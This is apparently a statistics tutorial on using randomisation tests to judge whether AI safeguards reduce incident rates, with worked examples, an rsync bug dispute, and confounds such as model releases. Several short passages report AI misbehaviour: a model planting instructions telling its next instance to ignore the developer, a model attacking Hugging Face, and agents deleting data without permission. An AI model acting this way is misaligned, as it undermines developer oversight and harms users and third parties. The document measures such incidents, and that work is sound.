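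Zhang and Zhao's hospital trial shows how unreliable the results can be when exchangeability fails. The wards had different specialties, so patients in different wards were not interchangeable. When Zhang and Zhao reshuffled patients' wards, the 90% confidence interval for the rise in the logarithm of length of stay was 0.30 to 0.42 using the simple difference and 0.04 to 0.19 after adjusting for ward. These two intervals don't overlap. When they reshuffled the randomised order of the wards instead, the intervals were wider but consistent with each other, at −0.09 to 0.72 and 0.06 to 0.30 respectively.

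### Hypothetical assignment near the adoption date

For most safety changes, nobody drew the launch week at random, but it may have depended on accidents of scheduling, and the weeks around it may be fairly alike. In a method built on this idea, Cattaneo and colleagues treat the outcomes as fixed, as in a randomised experiment, and assume that close to the adoption date the assignment could have turned out differently. In Uruguay's reform of criminal procedure, for example, the random assignment is purely hypothetical because the reform began everywhere on 1 November 2017.

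In the version of the test called "treatment reversal", a coin flip decides whether to swap each neighbourhood's days before and after the reform. The null hypothesis is that the reform did not change the average number of reports after the reform date in any neighbourhood. The method also assumes that there is no trend, meaning that each neighbourhood would have had the same average before and after that date if the old procedure had applied throughout, and likewise if the new one had.

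The "adoption timing" version moves each neighbourhood's start date. With seven days on each side, the possible start dates were the real one and the six days before it, which gives 7⁶² possible assignments. This version doesn't need the no-trend assumption, but it needs the dates to be equally likely and independent across neighbourhoods. Its null hypothesis is that, in every neighbourhood, the reform's effects add up to zero over the days between any hypothetical start date and the real one.

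If the conditions for treatment reversal are taken literally, a neighbourhood with no trend and no effect from the reform must have exactly the same average before and after. Real counts will almost never match exactly, so there would be nothing to test. The test makes sense only if the averages can also vary at random, and then the coin flips need a different justification. Ritzwoller and colleagues give one in an example about households observed before and after a policy. If the households' changes are independent, and under the null each is equally likely to be a rise or a fall of the same size, then reversing the sign of any of them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Swapping a neighbourhood's two periods also reverses the sign of its change, so the calculation is identical. The test's validity then depends on whether the neighbourhoods vary independently.

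The no-trend assumption is more plausible over a few days than over a few months, so the length of the window matters. Cattaneo and colleagues choose it with a placebo date, on which nothing happened. They took the first Wednesday of October 2017, four weeks before the reform, and tested for an "effect" in longer and longer windows around it. The rule is to accept a window if the p-value is above about 0.15 in that window and in all shorter ones. The threshold is higher than the usual 0.05 because the main risk is overlooking a trend. The p-value was above 0.30 with 14 days on each side and below 0.06 with 15. With 21 days it was below 0.01, so the test found a highly significant effect although nothing had happened. Two other placebo dates gave roughly similar patterns, although some shorter windows also fell below 0.15.

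The study then tested the real date in three of the accepted windows. Reports are daily averages per neighbourhood:

| Days on each side | Reports before | Rise after the reform | p-value, treatment reversal | p-value, adoption timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.306 | 0.839 | 0.131 | not possible |
| 7 | 4.892 | 0.403 | 0.013 | 0.430 |
| 14 | 5.065 | 0.298 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The seven-day row shows the 8% rise, for which the two versions give very different results. Their results agree at 14 days, the longest window that passed the placebo check. Testing several windows gives several chances of a small p-value, so the study also tested them jointly. With treatment reversal, the joint p-values ranged from 0.064 to 0.172 for windows of one to seven days and from 0.004 to 0.064 for windows of one to fourteen days, depending on the statistic.

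### One shock and 62 neighbourhoods

One law covered all the neighbourhoods, so it is hard to believe that they could have received the reform independently. Any realistic alternative would have changed the assignment for all of them together. Treatment reversal would then allow only two assignments, with changes of equal size in opposite directions, so the two-sided p-value would always be 1. Adoption timing would allow seven or fourteen start dates, so its p-value could not be below 1/7 or 1/14. The small p-values in the table therefore come almost entirely from assuming independence.

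A shock that affects the whole city would make the p-values too small. The seven-day confidence interval with treatment reversal, 0.09 to 0.72 reports per neighbourhood, implies a standard error of about 10 reports a day for the city. That standard error includes only variation that is independent between neighbourhoods. The weather or a public holiday might also change the citywide level from one week to the next. If those changes had a standard deviation of 10 reports a day, only about 3% of the total, the p-value would rise from 0.013 to about 0.08.

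The study's checks on other years suggest that citywide changes of this kind were small. Cattaneo and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1 November and for the first Wednesday of November in 2015, 2016 and 2018. The seven-day change never exceeded 7 reports a day in either direction, compared with 25 in 2017, so the 2017 rise was probably unusual. But this argument compares 2017 with other years rather than using the hypothetical coin flips, and with only three other years, a ranking can't give a p-value below 1/4. The one-day comparisons are less reassuring. Reports fell by 54 on 1 November 2016, when the law hadn't changed, which is slightly more than the rise of 52 on the day of the reform. Treatment reversal gave that fall a p-value of 0.036.

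Checks on other years cannot rule out a separate shock in the same week as the reform. Cattaneo and colleagues accept that their assumptions cannot be tested, and that finding no effect on placebo dates is neither necessary nor sufficient for those assumptions to hold. An AI developer who splits a service's data into 62 countries and relabels each country independently would have the same problem. If a new model launches in every country in the same week as the safeguard, all 62 incident rates may fall together, and the p-value could be tiny even if the safeguard did nothing.

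A developer who still wants to use a hypothetical assignment can at least vary it. Picchetti (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments*, studies a case where the assignment is partly known. Clouds hamper the satellites that detect illegal deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. The new variation in cloud cover each period is as good as random, but nobody knows how strongly cloud cover persists from one period to the next. Picchetti computes a p-value for each possible degree of persistence and reports the largest, which is valid whatever the true degree is.

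A developer may also be unsure when the safeguard could have started. In the twelve-week example, the p-value is 1/6 if it could have started in any of weeks 5 to 10, and 2/9 if it could have started in any of weeks 3 to 11. The developer should report the larger value, 2/9 (0.22). This guards against choosing the wrong list of dates, but not against something else changing the incident rate at the same time as the safeguard starts.

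### No effect at all and no effect on average

Developers usually care more about a safeguard's average effect than about the sharp null hypothesis. A safeguard that prevents one incident in week 10 and causes another in week 11 violates the sharp null but has no effect on average. The average null is harder to test because it doesn't determine what would have happened under other labels. If week 10 had one incident with the safeguard, the average null allows for zero, one or five incidents without it, so the analyst can't fill in the relabelled data. According to Zhang and Zhao, Bernard Welch made clear in 1937 that randomisation tests apply to the sharp null and not to the average one.

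Rejecting the sharp null shows only that the safeguard had some effect in at least one unit and period, not that the effect was large, lasting or mostly in the same direction (Chen, 2026). *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset*, Chen's paper, covers experiments in which each unit switches to treatment at a random date and stays on it. If an outcome depends only on whether the treatment is on at the time, not on when it began, a suitable one-sided test is also valid for the wider null hypothesis that the safeguard never prevented an incident in any unit or period, although it may have caused some. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the safeguard prevented at least one incident. The developer can also test whether the reduction exceeded a chosen size in at least one unit and period.

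For exchangeable weeks, the equivalent distinction is between weekly counts that have the same distribution with and without the safety change and counts that only have the same average. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution and traffic is constant, there is no difference, because the average determines the whole distribution. The distinction matters when the change alters how incidents cluster. For example, a safeguard might stop most isolated failures but occasionally let through a whole batch, leaving the average the same and the weekly counts more variable.

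Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, work out what happens to an ordinary permutation test in such a case. Let there be m weeks before the change, whose counts have variance σ₀², and n weeks after it, whose counts have variance σ₁². If the averages are equal, the variance of the difference between the two sample averages is

σ₀²/m + σ₁²/n

while in large samples the variance across relabellings is approximately

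σ₀²/n + σ₁²/m

Because relabelling mixes the two groups, it in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's number of weeks. This gives the right result only if the groups are the same size or have the same variance. Suppose there are twice as many weeks before the safeguard as after it, and the later weeks have four times the variance. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then raise a false alarm about 9% of the time, however much data there was. If the earlier weeks had four times the variance instead, the false alarm rate would be about 2%, and the test would miss real improvements more often. Chung and Romano also warn that a test with too high a false alarm rate can get the direction of an effect wrong, so a safeguard that made things slightly worse can appear to have significantly improved them.

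Their remedy is to divide by the standard error, which statisticians call studentising:

S = (average before − average after) / √(s₀²/m + s₁²/n)

Here s₀² and s₁² are the sample variances, which the analyst recomputes for every relabelling. In large samples, S is approximately standard normal both across repeated samples and across relabellings, so the false alarm rate approaches the nominal level even if the variances differ. If the distributions are identical, the test is exact at any sample size. A similar result holds for randomly assigned treatments. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) reports that a studentised test is exact for the sharp null and, in large samples, conservative for the average null.

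Studentising can require hundreds of observations to bring the false alarm rate close to its intended level. Chung and Romano simulated tests at the 5% level that compared the medians of two normal distributions with the same centre but different spreads. With 13 observations in one group and 21 in the other, the false alarm rate was 15.2% without studentising and 14.6% with it. With 101 in each group, the rates were 23.1% and 6.2%, and with 401 in each they were 22.5% and 5.3%. Medians are harder to handle than averages, but a developer with a dozen weeks of data on rare incidents has a sample much closer in size to the smallest ones simulated here.

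In the twelve-week example, studentising leaves the p-value at 0.091, because the same 45 relabellings give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is still unreliable as a test of the average effect. Three of the four weeks after the safeguard had no incidents and the other had one, so the estimate of their variance is very imprecise. If the safeguard sometimes fails in batches, four weeks could easily pass without a batch.

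## How many incidents and periods does the test need?

A valid test is useless if it cannot produce a small p-value. With few comparison periods or few incidents, the result may not be significant even if the safeguard prevents every incident.

### The smallest possible p-value

The real labelling is always counted among the results at least as extreme as the one observed, so with M equally likely relabellings the p-value can't be below 1/M. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 20 relabellings. Three weeks before a change and three after it can be relabelled in exactly 20 ways. If a developer instead draws the start date at random from six possible dates, there are only six relabellings, and the p-value can't be below 1/6 however well the safeguard works.

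The smallest possible p-value is often higher than 1/M, because several relabellings can share the most extreme result. Phipson and Smyth note that this is especially common in two-sided tests with equal groups. With three weeks on each side, swapping every label gives a difference of the same size in the other direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Weeks without incidents have a similar effect. In the twelve-week example M is 495, but if the safeguard had also prevented the one later incident, six of the twelve weeks would have had no incidents. There are 15 ways to choose four weeks from six, so the p-value would have been 15/495, or 0.030, instead of 1/495.

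The number of incidents sets a separate limit, which is easiest to see in the conditional test. Suppose all n incidents happen before the change, and that period has a share f of the total exposure. If the change did nothing, each incident had a probability f of falling in the earlier period, so the p-value is fⁿ. It is 0.05 or less when n is at least ln(0.05)/ln(f):

| Share of exposure before the change | Incidents needed, with none after | p-value |
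|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 0.047 |

The number needed rises with f because a short later period could easily have been empty by chance. If the change did nothing, on average n(1 − f) of the incidents would fall after it. That figure is 2.5 in the first row and 2.9 in the last, and it approaches 3 as f approaches 1. So even a developer with years of earlier records has to wait until about three incidents would have been expected without the change.

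Cutting the weeks into shorter periods doesn't avoid this limit. Suppose eight incidents fall on eight different days in the first eight of twelve weeks, and none in the last four. Relabelling days instead of weeks makes M very large, but the p-value is 0.033, and it approaches the conditional test's 0.039 as the periods get shorter. Short periods also separate incidents that had a common cause, which relabelling whole weeks was meant to keep together.

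### Power

Suppose a service has 15 incidents in total, with equal exposure before and after a safeguard is introduced. If the safeguard did nothing, each incident was equally likely to occur before or after it. The probability that three or fewer occur after the change is 576/32,768, or 0.018, and the probability that four or fewer do is 0.059. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects the null hypothesis when three or fewer incidents occur after the change.

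Now suppose the safeguard halved the rate, so that θ = 0.5. Each incident then falls after the change with probability q = 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. The probabilities of zero, one, two and three incidents after the change are 0.002, 0.017, 0.060 and 0.130. Their sum, 0.21, is the test's power, so the test would fail about four times in five to detect a safeguard that halves the rate of serious incidents.

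The same calculation with other totals shows how power grows:

| Total incidents | Largest later count that is significant | False alarm rate | Power if the rate halves | Power if the rate falls by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% | 13% | 40% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1% | 10% | 48% |
| 15 | 3 | 1.8% | 21% | 77% |
| 20 | 5 | 2.1% | 30% | 90% |
| 30 | 10 | 4.9% | 58% | 99% |
| 60 | 23 | 4.6% | 83% | over 99% |

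The power to detect a halving falls slightly between five and ten incidents, because the counts are whole numbers and the test happens to be stricter with ten. Using a mid-p value recovers some of the lost power. With 15 incidents, a result with four of them after the change would then also be significant. This would raise the power to detect a halving from 21% to 40%, but the false alarm rate would be 5.9%.

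A developer can choose how long to wait for incidents, but not how many occur. At 1.25 incidents a week before the safeguard and half that after it, 60 incidents would take about 32 weeks on each side, and few AI services stay the same for that long. The conditional test has far less power in the twelve-week example, which has eleven incidents and only a third of its exposure after the change. There, the test rejects only if all eleven incidents came before the change. Its power is 9% if the safeguard halved the rate, and 35% if it cut the rate by 80%, as in the observed data.

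These figures assume independent incidents. If every cause produces two incidents, 30 incidents are only 15 independent events, and the power to detect a halving falls from 58% to 21%.

Low power also distorts significant results. With 15 incidents and equal exposure, a result is significant only if at least twelve incidents came before the change and at most three after it, so the estimated fall is at least 75%. If the true fall is 50%, every significant result exaggerates it. A developer who publishes only significant results will therefore overstate how much its safeguards reduce incidents.

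### Intervals for the rate ratio

An interval for θ is more informative than a p-value when incidents are few, because it shows which effects are compatible with the data. The analyst finds it by inverting the test, as in the twelve-week example, which means keeping every value of θ that the test doesn't reject.

The 95% interval excludes a value of θ as too high if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of a later count as low as the observed one, and as too low if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count as high. Suppose there are ten incidents before the change and five after it, with equal exposure, so the estimate of θ is 0.5. If θ were 1.6, each incident would have a 0.62 probability of falling after the change, and there would be about a 2.5% chance that five or fewer of the 15 fell there. The upper end of the interval is therefore 1.6, and the lower end, found the same way, is 0.13.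 With 40 incidents before and 20 after, the estimate is still 0.5, but the interval narrows to 0.28 to 0.88.

Relabelling whole weeks can also give an interval for θ. But to test any value other than 1, the analyst must first assume how the safeguard changes each week's count, for example that each incident independently has a 50% chance of being prevented.

To show that a change did no harm, a developer has to name the largest tolerable rise in the incident rate, say 20%, and collect enough data for the upper end of the interval for the rate ratio to fall below 1.2. A large p-value can't show this. In the case with ten incidents before and five after, the rate appears to have halved, but the data are also compatible with a 60% rise.

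### No incidents after the change

A period without incidents after a safeguard launches is stronger evidence that it works if more incidents would otherwise have been expected. If a service averages one serious incident every two months, a four-week period will have none more than 60% of the time, even without the safeguard.

When there are n incidents before a change and none after it, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the rate ratio has a simple form:

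θ_max = (t₀/t₁) × (20^(1/n) − 1)

With equal exposure before and after the change, three earlier incidents and no later ones give an upper limit of 1.7 on the rate ratio, so the data don't rule out a 70% rise. Five earlier incidents give a limit of 0.82, ten give 0.35 and twenty give 0.16. If the service in the twelve-week example had recorded no incidents in its last four weeks, the ten earlier ones would have given a limit of 0.70. The developer could have claimed a fall of at least 30%, rather than the raw fall of 100%.

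The test can't provide evidence that a safeguard works against a disaster that has never happened, though the safeguard may be very valuable. If n is zero, the formula gives a p-value of f⁰, which is 1, whatever the exposure.

A period with no incidents still gives an upper limit on the absolute rate. If N independent opportunities produce no incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/N, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Four million conversations without an incident are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.75 per million, which would mean 750 serious incidents a year for a service with a billion conversations a year.

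### Near misses and broader definitions

Counting more events can increase the test's power. Suppose a serious incident is an AI agent deleting a customer's data without permission, and for each one there are ten near misses, where the agent tries to delete data but lacks access. If a safeguard halves the rates of both, a test on 150 near misses has about 99% power, compared with 21% for a test on the 15 serious incidents.

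The gain from counting near misses together with serious incidents depends on the safeguard having the same proportional effect on both. It might instead stop clumsy attempts, which would have failed anyway, and miss the rarer ones that succeed. If there are 100 near misses and five serious incidents before the change, and 50 and five after it, the combined count falls from 105 to 55. That fall is highly statistically significant, although the number of serious incidents hasn't changed.

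Counting more kinds of events can also hide a real reduction in serious incidents. A safeguard that intercepts deletions at the last step turns serious incidents into near misses, so near misses rise when it works. A broad definition can also include events the safeguard was never meant to affect. If serious incidents fall from ten to five while 100 unrelated complaints arrive in each period, the combined count falls only from 110 to 105. A test on all 215 events then has about 8% power, lower than the 21% for a test on the 15 serious incidents alone.

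To check whether near misses and serious incidents respond alike, the developer has to compare their rate ratios, but there are too few serious incidents for a precise comparison. The argument for using near misses as a substitute therefore has to rest mostly on knowledge of how the harm arises. It is strongest when the near miss is an earlier step in the same chain of events and the safeguard acts before that step. The developer should still report the serious incidents and their interval separately.

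### Two releases of rsync

A dispute about rsync, a widely used program for copying files, shows these limits in real data. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* reports that the project released version 3.4.3 on 20 May 2026 to fix six security flaws. Users soon reported that the release had broken things that used to work. Critics noticed that the AI model Claude had helped with much of the code and blamed Claude for the bugs.

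Alexis Purslane (2026), in *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, tested the accusation. The question is the reverse of a safety test, since it asks whether a change made things worse, but the method is the same. Releases take the place of weeks, bugs are the incidents and commits, which are individual changes to the code, are the exposure. Two releases contained Claude-assisted commits:

| Release | Bugs | Commits | Claude-assisted commits | Bugs per 10 commits |
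|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.2 | 4 | 50 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 3.4.3 | 23 | 34 | 28 | 6.76 |

The two later releases have an average of 3.78. Purslane listed all 595 pairs of the 35 earlier releases and found 271 with an average at least that high, which gives a p-value of 0.46. Strictly, the list should include the real pair, so the test should use every pair from all 37 releases. In that version, 305 of 666 pairs have an average at least that high, and the p-value is still 0.46.

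Purslane later weighted the bugs by severity. AI Beat (2026) and Herm-an's Workshop's *The rsync Outrage Had No Data. Now It Does* (2026) both report that this version covered 36 releases, one fewer than the first table. Its p-value was again 0.46. The average fell to 1.65 for the two Claude-assisted releases and 2.95 for the others.

#### What the test could have detected

Two releases can be too few, even though 666 relabellings allow a p-value as small as 1/666, or 0.0015. One earlier release, 3.4.1, had 102 bugs in nine commits, a rate of 113. It appears in 34 of Purslane's 595 pairs, or 5.7%, and each of those pairs averages at least 56.7. The Claude-assisted releases would therefore have needed an average of about 57, fifteen times the real figure, to reach the 5% level. Version 3.4.3 would have needed about 385 bugs instead of 23.

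Suppose that without Claude's help, the two releases would have resembled a random pair of earlier ones. If that help had doubled their bug rates, the test would have detected the increase 6% of the time, hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. It would have detected a tenfold increase 38% of the time.

The outlier is probably an artefact of how Purslane assigned bugs to releases. When Purslane posted *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?* on the forum Hacker News, as logicprog, a commenter called aesthesia pointed out that 3.4.1 came out a day after 3.4.0. Purslane attributed most bugs to the latest release at the time of the report, so the count for 3.4.1 included bugs that 3.4.0 had introduced. Merging the two releases gives 108 bugs in 69 commits, a rate of 15.7. The p-value barely changes, at 0.47, but the average needed for significance falls from 57 to about 12.6, and the power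 to detect a doubling rises from 6% to 33%.

One of the tests in the later version could not have produced a statistically significant result. It split the releases at the median bug rate and applied Fisher's exact test, the calculation behind the eight cups of tea, to check whether the two Claude-assisted releases were more likely to be in the worse half. The p-value was 0.74. Two releases chosen at random both land in the worse half nearly a quarter of the time, so the p-value would have been about 0.23 even if both Claude-assisted releases had landed there.

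#### The direction of the effect

Purslane accepted that the data couldn't determine the size of any effect, but argued that they showed its direction, because the Claude-assisted average of 3.78 was half the historical average of 7.59. That difference depends on giving every release equal weight, so that 3.4.1, with nine commits, counts as much as 3.0.0, with 909. Dividing total bugs by total commits gives 3.2 bugs per ten commits for the Claude-assisted releases and 2.1 for the earlier ones, a rate ratio of about 1.6, which points towards harm.

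The conditional test on these totals gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, but this isn't reliable evidence against Claude because bug rates vary far too much between rsync's releases. Relabelling whole releases, with the same pooled rate as the statistic, gives a p-value of 0.34, so the data don't settle even the direction of any effect.

#### Absence of evidence

Several people on Hacker News objected that two releases can't show that Claude did no harm. The commenter runarberg criticised Purslane for calling the p-value of 0.74 a "decisive no" when there wasn't enough data to say either way. Another, xmddmx, suspected that the test had very little power, and the figures above confirm this.

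Purslane replied that the lack of data counted against the critics, who were relying on the same two releases, and that anyone who accused Claude of ruining rsync needed positive evidence. As logicprog, Purslane also edited the disputed passage and said the analysis claimed only that these two releases were unremarkable and did not predict future ones.

The reply is a valid answer to people who treated the bugs in 3.4.3 as proof, since a release like that is not unusual in rsync's history. It doesn't support the original article's stronger statements, which described the data as inconsistent with the claim that Claude had clearly made things worse. The test would usually miss even a tenfold increase, so its result can't rule out a doubling.

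Purslane's bug count also favoured the newest release, version 3.4.3, because it had been out for less than three weeks and users had had little time to find its bugs. In the article, Purslane dismissed the suggestion that more would surface, but conceded on Hacker News that this objection was fair.

More releases would help, but they come slowly. Tridgell (2026), in *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*, announced the next one on 12 August, twelve weeks after 3.4.3. With so few releases, examining individual bugs is probably more informative than comparing rates. Someone could trace each of the 23 bugs in 3.4.3 to the commit that introduced it and check whether Claude helped write it. One commenter whom Purslane quotes had begun this tracing and thought a security fix had exposed a mistake present in the code since 2007.

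## How do model releases, traffic shifts and reporting changes break the test?

A small p-value doesn't show that the safeguard caused the fall in incidents. AI services change constantly, and many of those changes, such as a new model or a surge of new users, are shared shocks, meaning events other than the safety change that alter incidents, exposure or detection across the whole system at once. Whether a shared shock invalidates the test depends on when it begins and how long it lasts.

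### What goes into a count

The expected number of recorded incidents in week t is a product of five terms:

expected count in week t = Eₜ × λ × Sₜ × Dₜ × θ^Aₜ

Eₜ is the exposure in week t, and λ is the baseline incident rate. Sₜ is a shock factor, which is 1 in an ordinary week and 2 in a week when the risk doubles for reasons unrelated to the safety change. Dₜ is the probability that the developer detects and records an incident. Aₜ is 0 before the safety change and 1 after it, so the rate ratio θ affects only the weeks after the change.

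Suppose S and D are steady on each side of the change, with values S₀ and D₀ before it and S₁ and D₁ after it. Dividing the counts by exposure then gives

recorded rate after / recorded rate before = θ × (S₁/S₀) × (D₁/D₀)

Comparing the weeks labelled "before" and "after" can only measure this whole product. In the twelve-week example the product was 0.2, which could mean that the safeguard prevented 80% of incidents. It could also mean that the safeguard prevented 20%, a new model halved the risk, and a faulty detector began to miss half of the incidents it used to catch, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 is also 0.2. If the developer doesn't know the exposure, the measured product also includes the ratio E₁/E₀.

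### Brief shocks and lasting shocks

If each week has its own shock, and these shocks are independent and identically distributed, the weeks are still exchangeable, so relabelling whole weeks gives a valid p-value. The conditional test doesn't, because it treats every incident as independent.

For example, suppose the weekly shock factor follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that about one week in twenty has more than three times the average risk. An ineffective safeguard is introduced after six of twelve weeks, with equal traffic. With 15 incidents in total, the conditional test at the 5% level gives a false positive 7.9% of the time, compared with 1.8% without shocks. With 60 incidents in the same twelve weeks, the rates are 25% and 4.6%. The error grows because the test assumes that 60 incidents will split more evenly than 15, but the weekly shocks keep the split uneven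 however many incidents there are.

A model release usually shifts the incident rate until the next release, so the weeks before and after it are not exchangeable, and relabelling whole weeks no longer gives a valid p-value. Suppose a new model halves the rate from week 5 of the twelve-week example, and a safeguard that has no effect is added in week 9. The last four weeks then have a quarter of the expected incidents instead of a third, and the chance that at most one of eleven independent incidents falls there rises from 7.5% to 20%. If the model had doubled the rate instead, the chance would be 3%, and the test would be more likely to miss a safeguard that worked. A developer who knows the release date can at least drop the first four weeks and compare weeks 5 to 8 with weeks 9 to 12.

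That option is unavailable when the lasting shock begins on the same date as the safety change. A new model that halves the incident rate can then have exactly the same effect on the weekly counts as a safeguard that halves it, as in the earlier case of a release in week 9. Any statistic computed from the counts, under any relabelling of the weeks, would have the same distribution whichever one lowered the rate, so separating their effects requires information beyond the counts and dates.

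### Why more data doesn't help

With equal exposure on each side and independent incidents, the conditional test credits a useless safeguard this often when a model release coincides with it:

| Effect of the release | 15 incidents | 60 incidents | 120 incidents | 600 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Rate falls by 20% | 4.6% | 21% | 30% | 85% |
| Rate halves | 21% | 83% | 98% | over 99% |

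The first row stays below 5%, as it should. In the other rows, a wrong conclusion becomes more likely as data accumulates, because the test detects a real fall in the rate and the developer attributes it to the wrong cause. With 600 incidents, a release that lowers the rate by only a fifth usually makes the safeguard look effective.

Confidence intervals go wrong in the same way. If a model release halves the incident rate and the safeguard does nothing, 60 incidents will typically split into 40 before and 20 after. The interval for the rate ratio is then 0.28 to 0.88, which excludes the safeguard's true value of 1. More data would narrow the interval around 0.5.

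Releases cause false alarms even if they are as likely to raise the incident rate as to lower it. If half of them halve the rate and half double it, the errors in the estimated effect tend to cancel over many safeguards, but the false alarms remain. With 60 incidents, a useless safeguard would appear effective in the one-sided test in about 42% of cases, nearly all of them from releases that halved the rate. When a release doubles the rate and the safeguard halves it, the two effects cancel, and the test is no more likely to detect the safeguard than to raise a false alarm when nothing has changed.

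### Model releases

Releases can move incident rates by this much in practice. Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders on ChatGPT conversations from four successive OpenAI models. The table shows some of their results, in incidents per 100,000 responses. "Violent wrongdoing" means helping with requests that involve violent harm or related crimes.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
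|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

A new hate-speech filter that did nothing would have appeared to cut hateful responses by 53% if it had been released with GPT-5.2, and to more than double them if released with GPT-5.4. The samples for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 contained about 200,000 conversations each, so the 53% fall corresponds to a drop from roughly 76 hateful responses to 36. The conditional test would give that drop a p-value of about 0.0001.

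The direction of the bias is hard to predict. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, hateful responses more than tripled while help with violent wrongdoing fell by 44%. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, the rate rose by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight of 27 cases and fell by at least that factor in five. OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of these changes, but those updates are also shared shocks.

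Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation within one deployment was larger than the typical change between deployments, but that the largest changes occurred between deployments. A developer therefore can't assume that a release will stay within the ordinary fluctuation between releases.

Developers often launch safeguards and models together because a more capable model needs stronger protection. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* describes one such launch, on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released the model with automatic controls on high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a control was triggered, the session moved to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said this would affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but users soon reported many false positives, including an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology. A comparison of incident rates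 before and after 9 June would mix the effects of the new model, the controls, the switch to the weaker model in some sessions, and any change in what frustrated researchers chose to ask.

### Growth and changes in use

Growth in traffic makes a safeguard look worse only if the analyst counts incidents without dividing by exposure (the amount of use). Dividing by exposure does not correct for changes in how people use the model.

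Suppose a fifth of an AI service's conversations are agentic tasks, in which the AI acts through outside tools. These have 5.25 incidents per million conversations, the rest have 0.25, and the overall rate is 1.25. If the agentic share falls to a tenth, perhaps because the developer moves those tasks to a separate product, the overall rate falls by 40% to 0.75, although neither kind of conversation has become safer. If the agentic share doubles to two fifths, the overall rate rises to 2.25. A safeguard that halved both rates at the same time would bring the overall rate to 1.125, so it would appear to have reduced incidents by only 10%.

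The direction of the bias thus depends on whether riskier uses are growing or shrinking. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the seasons among the things that can change the mix of uses. Changes in privacy settings also alter which conversations the developer is allowed to analyse.

Their study also gives an idea of how large the effect can be. They had GPT-5.4 write new responses to two sets of conversations, one from the period when GPT-5.2 was deployed and one from its own deployment. The model and the test set-up were the same, so the differences came from the conversations and from sampling error. Across 20 categories of misbehaviour, the largest difference was about 2.5-fold. The conversations also contained earlier replies from different models, so this doesn't purely reflect a change in users. Still, for at least one category, a shift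 like this could be as large as the effect of a very good safeguard.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that changes in users, tasks and settings make models harder to compare. One of the company's approaches is to run different models on a fixed set of real conversations, which holds those factors constant. However, this measures how a model would respond to those conversations, not how many incidents occurred in the live service. The company also notes that rare failures may take long observation to detect.

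### One cause, many incidents

A single attacker or software bug can produce a burst of incidents. A burst before a safety change makes the change look effective, and one after it makes the change look harmful. Relabelling whole weeks accounts for bursts that begin and end within a week, provided they are equally likely in every week.

Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of the summaries it wrote to carry its work forward. One instruction was for the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. Suppose a developer counted 27 such incidents before a fix and none after it, with equal exposure. The conditional test would give a p-value below one in 100 million. If all 27 had one cause, they would count as a single event, and the p-value would be 0.5.

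A single incident can also produce many news reports. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 driverless-car incidents, which led to 565 media reports. They found that the variance of their monthly data was 12 to 14 times the mean, whereas a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. There were never more than four incidents a month, too few to produce that ratio, so it probably describes the reports. An analyst who counted each report as a separate incident would greatly overstate the evidence.

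Bugs that last for weeks are more troublesome. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates three faults in Anthropic's coding tool in 2026: a reduction in the default amount of reasoning (4 March to 7 April), a bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning (26 March to 10 April), and an instruction to keep answers short (16 to 20 April). These faults lowered the quality of the tool's work and were not safety incidents, but faults that raised the risk of an incident could follow the same pattern. In that case, a safeguard launched on 8 April, one day after the first fault ended and two days before the second did, would have appeared to cause the recovery.

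The developer may not know about such a shock when it runs the test. In one case, three faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a gradual decline that was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes an earlier case, from August and September 2025, in which three infrastructure faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's internal checks missed them at first, and the company identified them only after many users had complained.

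### Detection and reporting

Better detection makes a safeguard look less effective than it is. If a safeguard halves the number of incidents while a new monitor raises the share detected from 40% to 80%, the recorded count doesn't change. The two changes are likely to coincide, because the same concern often prompts both. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards and extended monitoring to most uses of its frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the monitoring now covers every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

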